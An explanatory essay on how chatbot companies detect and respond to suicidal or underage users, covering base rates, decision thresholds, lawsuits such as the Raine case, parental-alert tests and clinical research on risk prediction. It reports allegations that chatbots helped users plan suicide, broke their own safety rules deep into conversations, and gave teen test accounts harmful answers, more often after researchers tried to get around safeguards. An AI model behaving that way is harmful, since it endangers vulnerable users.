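A chatbot user in danger can go without help because the detector never flags them, nobody acts on the flag, or the response is too late or wrong. Only the first of these is a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, but it can't help when nobody acts on flags, and it may delay help for people in danger by giving reviewers more false alarms to read.

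### Failing to detect, to act or to respond well

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that some content got past the company's filters, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. The post also says that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but break its own safety rules many messages later.

When a chatbot doesn't alert anyone about a suicidal user, outsiders often can't tell whether the software failed to detect the risk or detected it but had no way of alerting anyone. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* describes a lawsuit in which the parents of a 13-year-old girl allege that Google's chatbot Gemini helped her plan her suicide and never alerted them or her school. She did not attempt suicide, and Google says its AI search features direct people to support. If the allegation is true,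 either failure could explain why her parents weren't alerted.

Closing a flagged user's account can also leave a company knowing less about that user. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user for planning gun violence, and OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Authorities say the user killed eight people. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and that its public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Closing a suicidal user's account could have the same effect, because a new account has no history for a detector to use.

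### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. They say OpenAI's software detected his distress hundreds of times and nobody acted.

The Raines allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image their son sent. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT had also stored his age, 16. According to the Raines, OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but its systems never stopped one.

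Even a threshold of 90% would have produced 23 flags, so on these figures the threshold was not the main problem. A horror writer might trigger as many flags, but a person reading the conversations could probably have told the difference.

The Raines also say the software gave the last photograph their son uploaded, hours before his death, a score of 0% for self-harm risk, despite what he had written in the previous months. If that is accurate, the software probably scored the image without considering his earlier messages.

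The Raines cite an OpenAI claim that the software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure alone doesn't show that the software catches much of this content. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and at that rate a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

OpenAI denied in a court filing in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.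 In a passage that Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes, OpenAI blamed the death at least in part on his "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI told PolitiFact that the Raines had quoted his chats selectively and that it had given the court full transcripts under seal. The Raines' lawyer called OpenAI's attempt to shift liability disingenuous.

The 377 flags and the 100 referrals could both be real. If ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to help, it detected at least some of the danger, so detection seems even less likely to have been the main failure. The remaining dispute is over whether OpenAI should have done something else once the referrals had plainly not worked, and whether ChatGPT's other replies contributed to his death.

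No court appears to have decided either point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among a dozen that a San Francisco court is handling together. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be legally responsible.

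### Do alerts reach parents?

Adam Raine died before OpenAI introduced parental alerts. In late 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested them for its report *Safety Not Found*. Researchers registered four accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds, one each in Ireland, the UK, the US and Canada, and linked each to a parent account in the same country. They asked about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports the results.

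| Country of account | Alerts to the parent account |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 2 |
| UK | 1 |
| US | 0 |
| Canada | 0 |

All three alerts were about suicide and self-harm. The lack of alerts about eating disorders is a concern if the tests took place after August 2026, when OpenAI extended its alerts to that subject. A missing alert about drugs is a false negative only if OpenAI intends the system to send alerts about drugs.

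Four accounts are far too few to estimate sensitivity. Two of the four parents received an alert, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. With one account per country, the test can't show that alerts work better in Ireland than in Canada. If every account had a 50% chance of triggering an alert, the American and Canadian accounts would both fail to trigger one a quarter of the time. The accounts also belonged to researchers, and real teenagers in distress may write differently.

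The test does provide evidence against a very high sensitivity. If the system alerted parents in 95% of cases like these, the chance of two or more of the four accounts going without an alert would be only about 1.4%.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to *Safety Not Found*, but it responded to a similar test by Common Sense Media. Testers linked about a dozen teenagers' accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with ChatGPT for up to an hour. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that parents received no alerts, while the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports a handful. OpenAI said that alerts may take a few hours to start working after a family links its accounts, and that a technical fault might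 have delayed them. Common Sense Media stood by its findings and said OpenAI had confirmed before the test that the teenage version was fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

OpenAI's explanation may be right, but it would do little to reassure a mother who links the accounts because she is afraid of what might happen that same night.

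Another family says an alert could have saved their son. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents allege that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). It is unclear whether they had linked their accounts to his, which OpenAI's alerts require.

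### Minors who get the adult version

Age prediction has reportedly mistaken about 12% of minors for adults at times. These minors keep some protection, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to give anyone instructions for self-harm. But they lose the teenage version's limits on role play and dieting content. They also lose the rule, described in Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, that ChatGPT must not help teenagers hide risky behaviour from their caregivers.

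A 14-year-old misclassified as an adult might spend months in a romantic role play with ChatGPT, or get dieting advice meant for a 30-year-old. If she lied about her age to get the adult version, she has little reason to link her account to a parent's.

Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT left its testers in the adult version even after they said they were 13. According to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*, OpenAI apparently replied that it needs more than one piece of evidence to decide someone's age and that it applies some protections in the meantime.

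Correct classification doesn't guarantee safe answers either. In *Safety Not Found*, accounts registered to 13-year-olds got harmful responses to 41% of 120 initial prompts, and to 82% after the researchers tried to get around the safeguards. The researchers chose risky subjects and counted an answer as harmful even if it came with a warning, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use.

Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT gave a helpline number less often after the teenage version launched. Three child psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis response, and ChatGPT gave a number for 33% of them before the launch and 23% after. OpenAI says its data show under-18s were seeing helplines more often during the period. Both could be true, since OpenAI's figure covers all under-18s and might have risen because more of them were in distress.

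### Why the absence of a flag is weak reassurance

Nearly everyone a distress detector doesn't flag is unaffected, but this would be true even if the detector didn't work. In the next table, 0.15% of a million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and the false positive rate is 1% except when the detector is off.

| Detector | People missed | Unflagged users who are unaffected |
|---|---|---|
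| 90% sensitivity | 150 | 99.985% |
| 50% sensitivity | 750 | 99.92% |
| Switched off | 1,500 | 99.85% |

Even without a detector, a company could truthfully announce that more than 99.8% of its unflagged users showed no signs of suicidal planning. On a service with 800 million users, the small differences in the last column amount to many people, with 120,000 missed in the top row and 1.2 million in the bottom row.

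Getting no alert is least reassuring for parents who already have a reason to worry. Suppose a father thinks there is a 30% chance that his daughter is suicidal and has been telling ChatGPT about it. If alerts reach parents in 80% of such cases and the false alert rate is 1%, getting no alert should lower his estimate to about 8%. If alerts reach parents in only 20% of such cases, his estimate should still be about 26%. If alerts aren't active yet, his estimate should stay at 30%. OpenAI hasn't published the share of cases in which parents get an alert, so he can't know which of these applies.

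Tom Siegel, who runs the Common Sense Media institute behind the test, warned that the teenage version could give parents "false confidence" in its alerts. That would be worse than having no alerts if it stopped a parent from asking their child how they were. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Setting up the alerts may also lead some families to talk about suicide when they otherwise never would have.

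### Why misses get more attention than false alarms

A missed user who dies is an identifiable person with a family and, often, a record of the conversations. California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, will take effect in July 2027 and covers crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs who filed complaints against OpenAI in one week in October 2026. Not all of the complaints were about missed users.

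A woman who spends ten minutes proving she is an adult has no comparable story, and her loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. Millions of such losses may add up to a lot of wasted time and unwanted exposure, but each person bears little of it. Courts do hear some complaints about intrusion, such as the suit by students in Lawrence, Kansas, over school monitoring. One of the October suits against OpenAI is a proposed class action, a form that lets many people with small claims sue together.

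Many misses are hard to detect. The Raines say they would never have learned of ChatGPT's role if they hadn't searched their son's devices. A 14-year-old whom the system fails to flag as under 18, and whose eating gets slightly worse, may never connect the change with a chatbot. Successes are also hard to identify, because nobody can be sure that a particular person would have died without an alert.

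Known deaths can't show how well a detector works. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users die by suicide at the general population's rate, about 90,000 do so each year, whether or not ChatGPT has any influence. If one in ten of them had written about a plan, a detector that flagged 90% of these 9,000 people would miss 900, and one that flagged 99% would miss 90. Even with the better detector, there would be more than one death a week that a bereaved family could reasonably ask about.

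This attention probably pushes thresholds down. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it was tuning its thresholds so that protections would take effect when they should, and that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Within weeks, Altman announced an exception for some suicidal minors, and OpenAI introduced parental alerts with a low threshold. The timing doesn't prove the lawsuit caused these changes, and OpenAI was already working on some of them.

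Lawsuits can also lead companies to raise their thresholds for flagging users. The 377 flagged messages are evidence for the Raines only because OpenAI's software flagged them. If courts punished companies for ignoring flags but not for failing to flag messages, a company could reduce its legal risk by flagging fewer. OpenAI is already resisting a broad duty to act, arguing in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it should not have to warn the authorities of credible threats as psychotherapists must (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

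A low threshold can be reasonable because a death is so terrible. In the earlier bell-curve example, lowering the threshold so that the false positive rate rose from 1% to 5% found 75 more affected people per million users and added about 40,000 false flags, or 533 for each extra person found. That seems well worth it if a flag only displays a helpline number, but 533 needless police visits for each extra person found would be very hard to defend.

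The severity of suicide justifies a lower threshold for showing a banner than for sending the police. Public attention is a poor guide to that difference, because after a death people ask why the company didn't do more, and they can't easily picture the harm that stronger measures would have done to everyone else. This attention biases a company when it leads to drastic responses that the company would reject if it counted both missed cases and false alarms. Such responses could also scare suicidal users into silence. Their families would then find no worrying messages, so the company might face fewer lawsuits even if more people died.

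## When is it right to act on a flag that is probably wrong?

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on if the response would help an affected person far more than it would hurt an unaffected one. Suppose there is a 12% chance that a flagged woman is planning suicide. Showing her a helpline number makes sense, but sending the police to her flat probably doesn't.

### A rule for deciding

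Call the probability that she is affected p. If she is, acting brings a benefit B, and if she isn't, acting does a harm H. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

p > H / (H + B)

Rousson and Zumbrunn derive the rule this way for medical treatment in *Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011). An older version, from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, defines B as the difference treatment makes to a sick patient and H as the difference it makes to a healthy one (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, *The threshold model revisited*, 2018).

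B is therefore much smaller than the value of a life, because most responses save only a few of the people who need saving. Suppose saving a life is worth a million times as much as sparing someone an unneeded banner, and a banner saves one in every 1,000 people planning suicide who see it. Then B is 1,000 times H, and the banner is worth showing to anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of planning suicide.

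| Response | Assumed ratio of H to B | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Alert to family | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Police visit | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The police visit needs the highest probability that the flag is correct, because it can seriously harm an unaffected person. It may also frighten or injure someone who really is suicidal, which reduces B.

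Nobody has measured these ratios, and Rousson and Zumbrunn say they vary between clinicians and between patients. If the ratio for a family alert were 1 to 3, the required probability would be 25%, and if it were 1 to 30, it would be about 3%. Two reasonable people could therefore disagree about alerting the family of a user with a 12% chance of planning suicide, even if they agreed on all the facts.

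The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the values a threshold implies. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats anyone with at least a 5% chance of disease and must therefore think an untreated case is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. In the earlier age-prediction example, lowering the threshold restricted nine more adults for each extra minor it found. A company that made this change would be assuming that the good of restricting one minor is at least nine times the harm of restricting one adult.

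The formula has to change when the flag predicts something the response is meant to prevent, such as a suicide attempt. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the attempt would otherwise count twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. They propose acting when the risk exceeds the harm of the response divided by the share of events it prevents. If a series of phone calls prevents 17% of attempts, and receiving the calls is a thousandth as bad as an attempt, the calls are worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above about 0.6%. If they prevented only 5%, the risk would have to be above 2%.

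### Why one detector needs several thresholds

If 0.15% of users are planning suicide, the detector assumed earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, is right for about 12% of the users it flags. This is more than the 9% the rule requires for alerting a family, but a company still shouldn't alert the family of everyone it flags, because 12% is an average. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, a user who only just reaches the detector's threshold has about a 1% chance of planning suicide, so under the rule the company shouldn't alert her family.

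To follow the rule, the company has to set a separate threshold for each response. For family alerts, it should keep lowering the threshold until finding one more affected user would mean alerting the families of more than ten unaffected users. The next table gives the results for a million users, 1,500 of whom are planning suicide.

| Response | Affected users it reaches | Unaffected users it reaches | Share of responses that are right |
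|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1,459 | 45,300 | 3% |
| Alert to family | 1,109 | 1,500 | 43% |
| Police visit | 751 | 155 | 83% |

If the company used a single threshold for every response, it would have to either withhold the banner from hundreds of people who need it or needlessly send police to tens of thousands. Three thresholds let it give almost everyone planning suicide at least a helpline number and limit drastic responses to the users with the highest scores.

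The last row is probably too optimistic, because fiction about suicide can also get very high scores. A company would need to check its flags at that level before relying on them.

### Can a 1% chance of an attempt be enough?

Most models that predict suicide from health records are wrong about more than 99% of the people they flag. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues asked how accurate a model has to be before a health system should use it, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021). They simulated US primary care patients, of whom about 175 in 100,000 attempt suicide each year. In the simulation, everyone the model flags has a short appointment, then gets either a few follow-up phone calls or about 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy.

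| | Phone calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Yearly cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Share of flagged patients who must be heading for an attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Share who must be heading for death by suicide | 0.07% | 0.2% |

So the calls can be worth paying for even if more than 99% of the people who get them would not have attempted suicide. Ross and colleagues compare this with other preventive medicine. US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes 0.6% to 2%, and few people think of the patients who would not have had a stroke as false positives.

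In one example, a model with 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags about 5,000 of every 100,000 patients, and phoning them prevents about six attempts a year. That is about 850 flagged patients for each attempt prevented, and almost 10,000 for each death prevented. Phoning that many people is reasonable, but sending police to them would be indefensible.

The results depend on how much a health system will pay. Ross and colleagues set the limit at $150,000 for each additional year of healthy life. With a limit of $50,000, a model with 95% specificity would need a sensitivity of 57%, instead of 17%, to justify the calls. They left out possible harms such as stigma because they lacked data.

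The weakest assumption is that the calls and therapy work. Most of the evidence for them came from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt, and at the time nobody had tested them on outpatients whom a health system had sought out. If they worked half as well as assumed, the model would have to be right about roughly twice the share of people it flagged to justify offering them, and if they didn't work at all, even a perfect model wouldn't justify it.

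A large trial has since shown that this concern is serious. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) studied 18,882 outpatients at four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts in a routine questionnaire. They randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus an offer of one of two mostly online programmes. Offering care management did not reduce self-harm. Patients who were offered training in skills from a therapy for people with intense emotions had a significantly higher risk of self-harm than those who were not, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022).

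These patients had reported their suicidal thoughts themselves, so they were more like the users a distress detector flags than like people a model picks out from old diagnoses. But few of them engaged much with the programmes, and all had access to specialist mental health care, as SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes. Many chatbot users have no such care, so an offer of help could make more difference to them. Simon and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News (2022), said their findings were not an argument against systematic efforts to identify people at risk. But the findings do show that a company can't assume a gentle message is harmless or helpful until someone has tested it.

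### The Veterans Affairs programme

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has acted on flags that are mostly wrong. Its REACH VET programme calculates a suicide risk score for every patient each month and flags the top 0.1% at each medical centre. A coordinator notifies each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and tries to contact them.

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the model to five months of records from 2018. Only 0.054% of flagged patients died by suicide within 30 days, and 98.1% of the suicides were among patients the model hadn't flagged. Even a perfect model would have been right in only about 2.8% of cases, because the programme flagged about 6,300 patients each month and about 180 patients died by suicide. The model did much better when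 suicide attempts were counted too. About 5.2% of flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days, well above the 0.8% that Ross and colleagues required for phone calls.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, examined whether acting on the flags helped. They compared flagged patients with patients just below the cut-off, and made the same comparison for the period before the programme began, because people flagged at their worst moment often improve anyway. Over six months, the programme was associated with more completed appointments, more new safety plans (written plans for coping with a crisis), fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts. The probability of a recorded attempt fell by 2 percentage points, or by 5 after adjusting for age and sex.

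That is encouraging, but the study wasn't randomised, and the groups' rates of recorded attempts were already changing differently before anyone was flagged. On the other hand, clinicians who watch a patient closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit.

Neither McCarthy and colleagues nor a later study showed that REACH VET reduced deaths. The later study, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), followed patients for up to two years. It estimated an 8% lower risk of suicide at two years, with a margin of error from 32% lower to 24% higher. Dent and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients. The data therefore can't show whether REACH VET saves some lives or none.

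The department launched a new version of the model in 2025. Its developers used records of more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the original model left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. All the evaluations above concern the older model.

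REACH VET is the best real example of useful action on weak flags, but its response is mild. A clinician who already treats the patient reviews the case and phones the patient. A chatbot company usually has no clinician who knows the user, so it would have to show that its own response works.

### Should care depend on a risk score?

Many clinicians think care shouldn't be based on prediction. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* quotes these recommendations as an acknowledgement that the scales aren't clinically useful. Instead, everyone who has self-harmed should have an assessment of their circumstances, strengths and needs. *New guidance for self-harm* says this assessment should be compassionate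 and collaborative.

*Suicide risk assessment* argues that wrongly labelling patients as low-risk or high-risk harms them. Clinicians typically do little to prevent suicide in patients they label low-risk, while patients labelled high-risk may have trauma treatment postponed or their movements restricted. *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure* opposes the most drastic response and warns that clinicians in several countries still use risk assessments to justify coercion, sometimes under another name.

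The main argument on the other side is that treatment is scarce. According to *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, which presents a newer prediction tool, most health systems can't offer 8 to 12 sessions of therapy to everyone who self-harms. Someone has to choose who gets it, and a well-tested score may be a better guide than a tired doctor's judgment.

Scarcity is a weak argument for rationing what a chatbot can offer, because giving one more person a helpline number or a careful reply takes almost no extra resources. It is a much better argument for rationing human reviewers' time. The clinicians' objection also applies more to some uses of a flag than to others. Asking someone how she is and what she needs because she was flagged is close to what NICE wants, whereas it warns against giving her less help because she wasn't.

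### What human review adds, and what it takes

A second review can make a flag much more likely to be right. At 800 million weekly users, the assumed detector flags about 1.08 million people who are planning suicide and 8.0 million who aren't. Suppose reviewers have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. They confirm 972,000 of the true flags and about 800,000 of the false ones, which raises the share of flags that are right from 12% to 55%. But they also dismiss 108,000 people who are planning suicide, so the share of people planning suicide who are found falls from 90% to 81%.

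The improvement is smaller if the same conversations mislead both the detector and the reviewers. If the reviewers let through 30% of the false flags instead of 10%, only 29% of the remaining flags would be right.

Reviewing every flag would also take about 19,000 people working 40 hours a week, since nine million flags a week at five minutes each come to 750,000 hours. Five minutes is a short time to read a conversation that may include several chapters of a novel. OpenAI aims to review trusted-contact cases in under an hour, which requires enough staff overnight as well.

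OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team. A team of 100 could handle 48,000 flags a week at five minutes each. Even if every flag were right, the team would reach only 4% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of planning suicide. So a company with a small team must send its reviewers far fewer flags, either by setting a much stricter threshold or by screening a smaller group, such as people who have chosen a trusted contact. In the earlier example with 8 million such people, about 190 reviewers would be enough.

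Sending a conversation to a reviewer is also a response to a flag, because a stranger then reads what someone wrote in private. In the full-scale example, this would happen to 8 million unaffected people every week. The loss of privacy is less harmful than a call to their parents, but a company should count it when choosing the detector's threshold.

### Making mistakes less harmful

A company can make acting on a weak flag easier to justify by improving the classifier or by making the response less harmful to people flagged by mistake. Reducing that harm, H, lowers the probability required to act under the rule.

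The easiest way to check a flag is to ask the user. Suppose a chatbot asks every flagged user whether she is thinking of ending her life, and 95% of those who are not planning suicide say no, as do 40% of those who are. A "yes" then raises the probability that she is planning suicide from 12% to about 62%, and a "no" lowers it to about 5%. A user who says no should still see a helpline number, but the company has less reason to contact her family. A clumsy question could make some people stop talking, so a company should test the wording first.

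Prior consent reduces the harm of an alert because the user has decided who will hear about it. OpenAI admits that a notification to a trusted contact may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through. A user who signs up anyway has in effect judged H and B for herself. But consent doesn't help people who never sign up, and they may include many who have no one to name.

Restrictions on suspected minors are easier to justify if an adult can undo them quickly. Suppose restricting a minor does four units of good. If a wrongly restricted adult needs a week to get the full version back, and this does four units of harm, the company should restrict only users who are more likely than not to be minors. If the adult can get it back in ten minutes and the harm falls to one unit, any chance above 20% is enough. OpenAI promises a fast and simple way back, so its preference for the safer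 version when in doubt is reasonable only to the extent that it keeps that promise.

Appeals that don't require a document do less harm if someone steals the data, but a selfie check often fails for the youngest adults. A 19-year-old without a credit card can't pass a credit card check, and a 15-year-old can pass one with a parent's card. A good system would offer several ways to appeal and ask for a document only if the others failed.

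A company can also protect all users without classifying them, as OpenAI does by training ChatGPT to refuse everyone instructions for suicide. The decision rule can be used to test whether this is justified, with the prevalence as the probability that a user is affected. If one user in ten is a minor, giving everyone the teenage version is better than giving it to no one only if it helps a minor more than nine times as much as it harms an adult. A ban on advice about extreme dieting could meet that condition, but a ban on violent fiction probably doesn't.

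By the same test, showing everyone a helpline banner is better than showing it to no one, since 0.15% is more than 0.1%. At the assumed ratio, though, using the detector to choose who sees it does almost three times as much net good, because it spares about 950,000 of every million users a banner they don't need. People also learn to ignore what they see every day. A helpline link in a menu might be a better permanent feature, because anyone could find it without having to look at it all the time.

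### Where people disagree

In a September 2025 post, Altman said that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. For adults, he wanted more freedom and strong privacy, and he compared conversations with an AI to conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. He accepted that asking adults for identification would compromise their privacy, but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. But OpenAI often has to guess who is a teenager, so it will apply the teenagers' ranking to some adults.

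Privacy and civil-liberties critics object to the scanning itself as well as to its mistakes. The students who sued over monitoring in Lawrence, Kansas, say it violated their privacy and press freedom, a complaint that would apply even if every alert had been right. On this view the decision rule is incomplete, because it counts only what happens after a flag and leaves out any harm from being scanned. In the earlier table, family alerts do a lot of good for the people they reach, but the average net benefit per user, across a million users, is only about 1% of the harm of one false alert. If the average user minds being scanned more than that, the alerts aren't worth having. Whether users mind that much would have to be measured, and the answer probably differs between a banner that nobody else sees and a system that can contact the police.

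Child-safety advocates such as Common Sense Media tend to worry more about the children a system misses than about the adults it wrongly flags. Children can't judge these risks as well as adults can, and a ten-minute selfie check does an adult little harm in comparison. This is a strong argument for setting a low threshold for mild restrictions, but a weaker one for alerting parents, because an alert, even a correct one, can endanger a child with an abusive parent.

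Clinicians who follow the NICE approach would object to letting a score decide anything important, but many would welcome a detector that prompted someone to ask a good question.

Some of these disagreements would shrink if companies published how often their flags were wrong and what happened afterwards. Someone who expects half of the flags to be right may change her mind about acting on them if she learns that only one in twenty is. Other disagreements are about values, which better data won't settle.

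### Can small harms to many people outweigh a few lives?

The decision rule adds up harms and benefits across different people, and philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate. In the earlier example, 45 million adults each lost ten minutes proving their age, or about 860 years in total. Someone who simply adds up time would say this is as bad as losing about 11 lifetimes, and that the age checks must prevent at least that much harm to be justified.

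T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of sum. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint remotely as serious as his. On this view, no number of ten-minute delays could outweigh a teenager's life.

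Alastair Norcross argued the opposite in 1997, that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He pointed out that we already accept such trades when we allow speed limits that save drivers a little time but lead to more deaths. Alex Voorhoeve took a middle position in 2014, that harms should be added up only if each is serious enough compared with the most serious harm on the other side. On this view, ten wasted minutes wouldn't count against a death, but a night in a psychiatric ward or being outed might.

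Voorhoeve's position fits most people's reactions to these systems fairly well. It explains why millions of unneeded banners seem trivial compared with saving one life, while hundreds of thousands of unneeded police visits don't. It also means that a company can't defend a harsh response just by pointing out that a death is worse than any single false alarm.

In Scanlon's example the rescuers know who is trapped, but nobody knows in advance which users a detector will save. Before the detector is switched on, each user faces a small chance of needing help and a larger chance of a false flag. If those chances were the same for everyone, and everyone weighed H and B in the same way, the decision rule would lead to the policy that each user would choose for herself, so no one would be sacrificed for anyone else.

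But users don't all have the same chances of being helped or harmed. A horror writer whom a detector wrongly flags every few weeks suffers far more of the harm than most users, and may be no more likely to benefit. A gay teenager with hostile parents has more to lose from an alert than his classmates do. Flagging can do more good than harm overall even though people like them can expect to be worse off, and they can reasonably ask the company to reduce their share of the harm before it uses the overall benefit to justify flagging.

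Even when a company is right to act on a flag, it owes something to the people it flags by mistake. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but he should still pay the owner for the furniture. Similarly, a company that restricts a 30-year-old because she might be 15 should tell her, give her a quick and free way to correct the mistake, and delete whatever she sends as proof. If it alerts a novelist's family to a suicide plan that was a scene in her book, it should tell them it was mistaken, if she wants it to, and take care not to flag her again for writing the same book.
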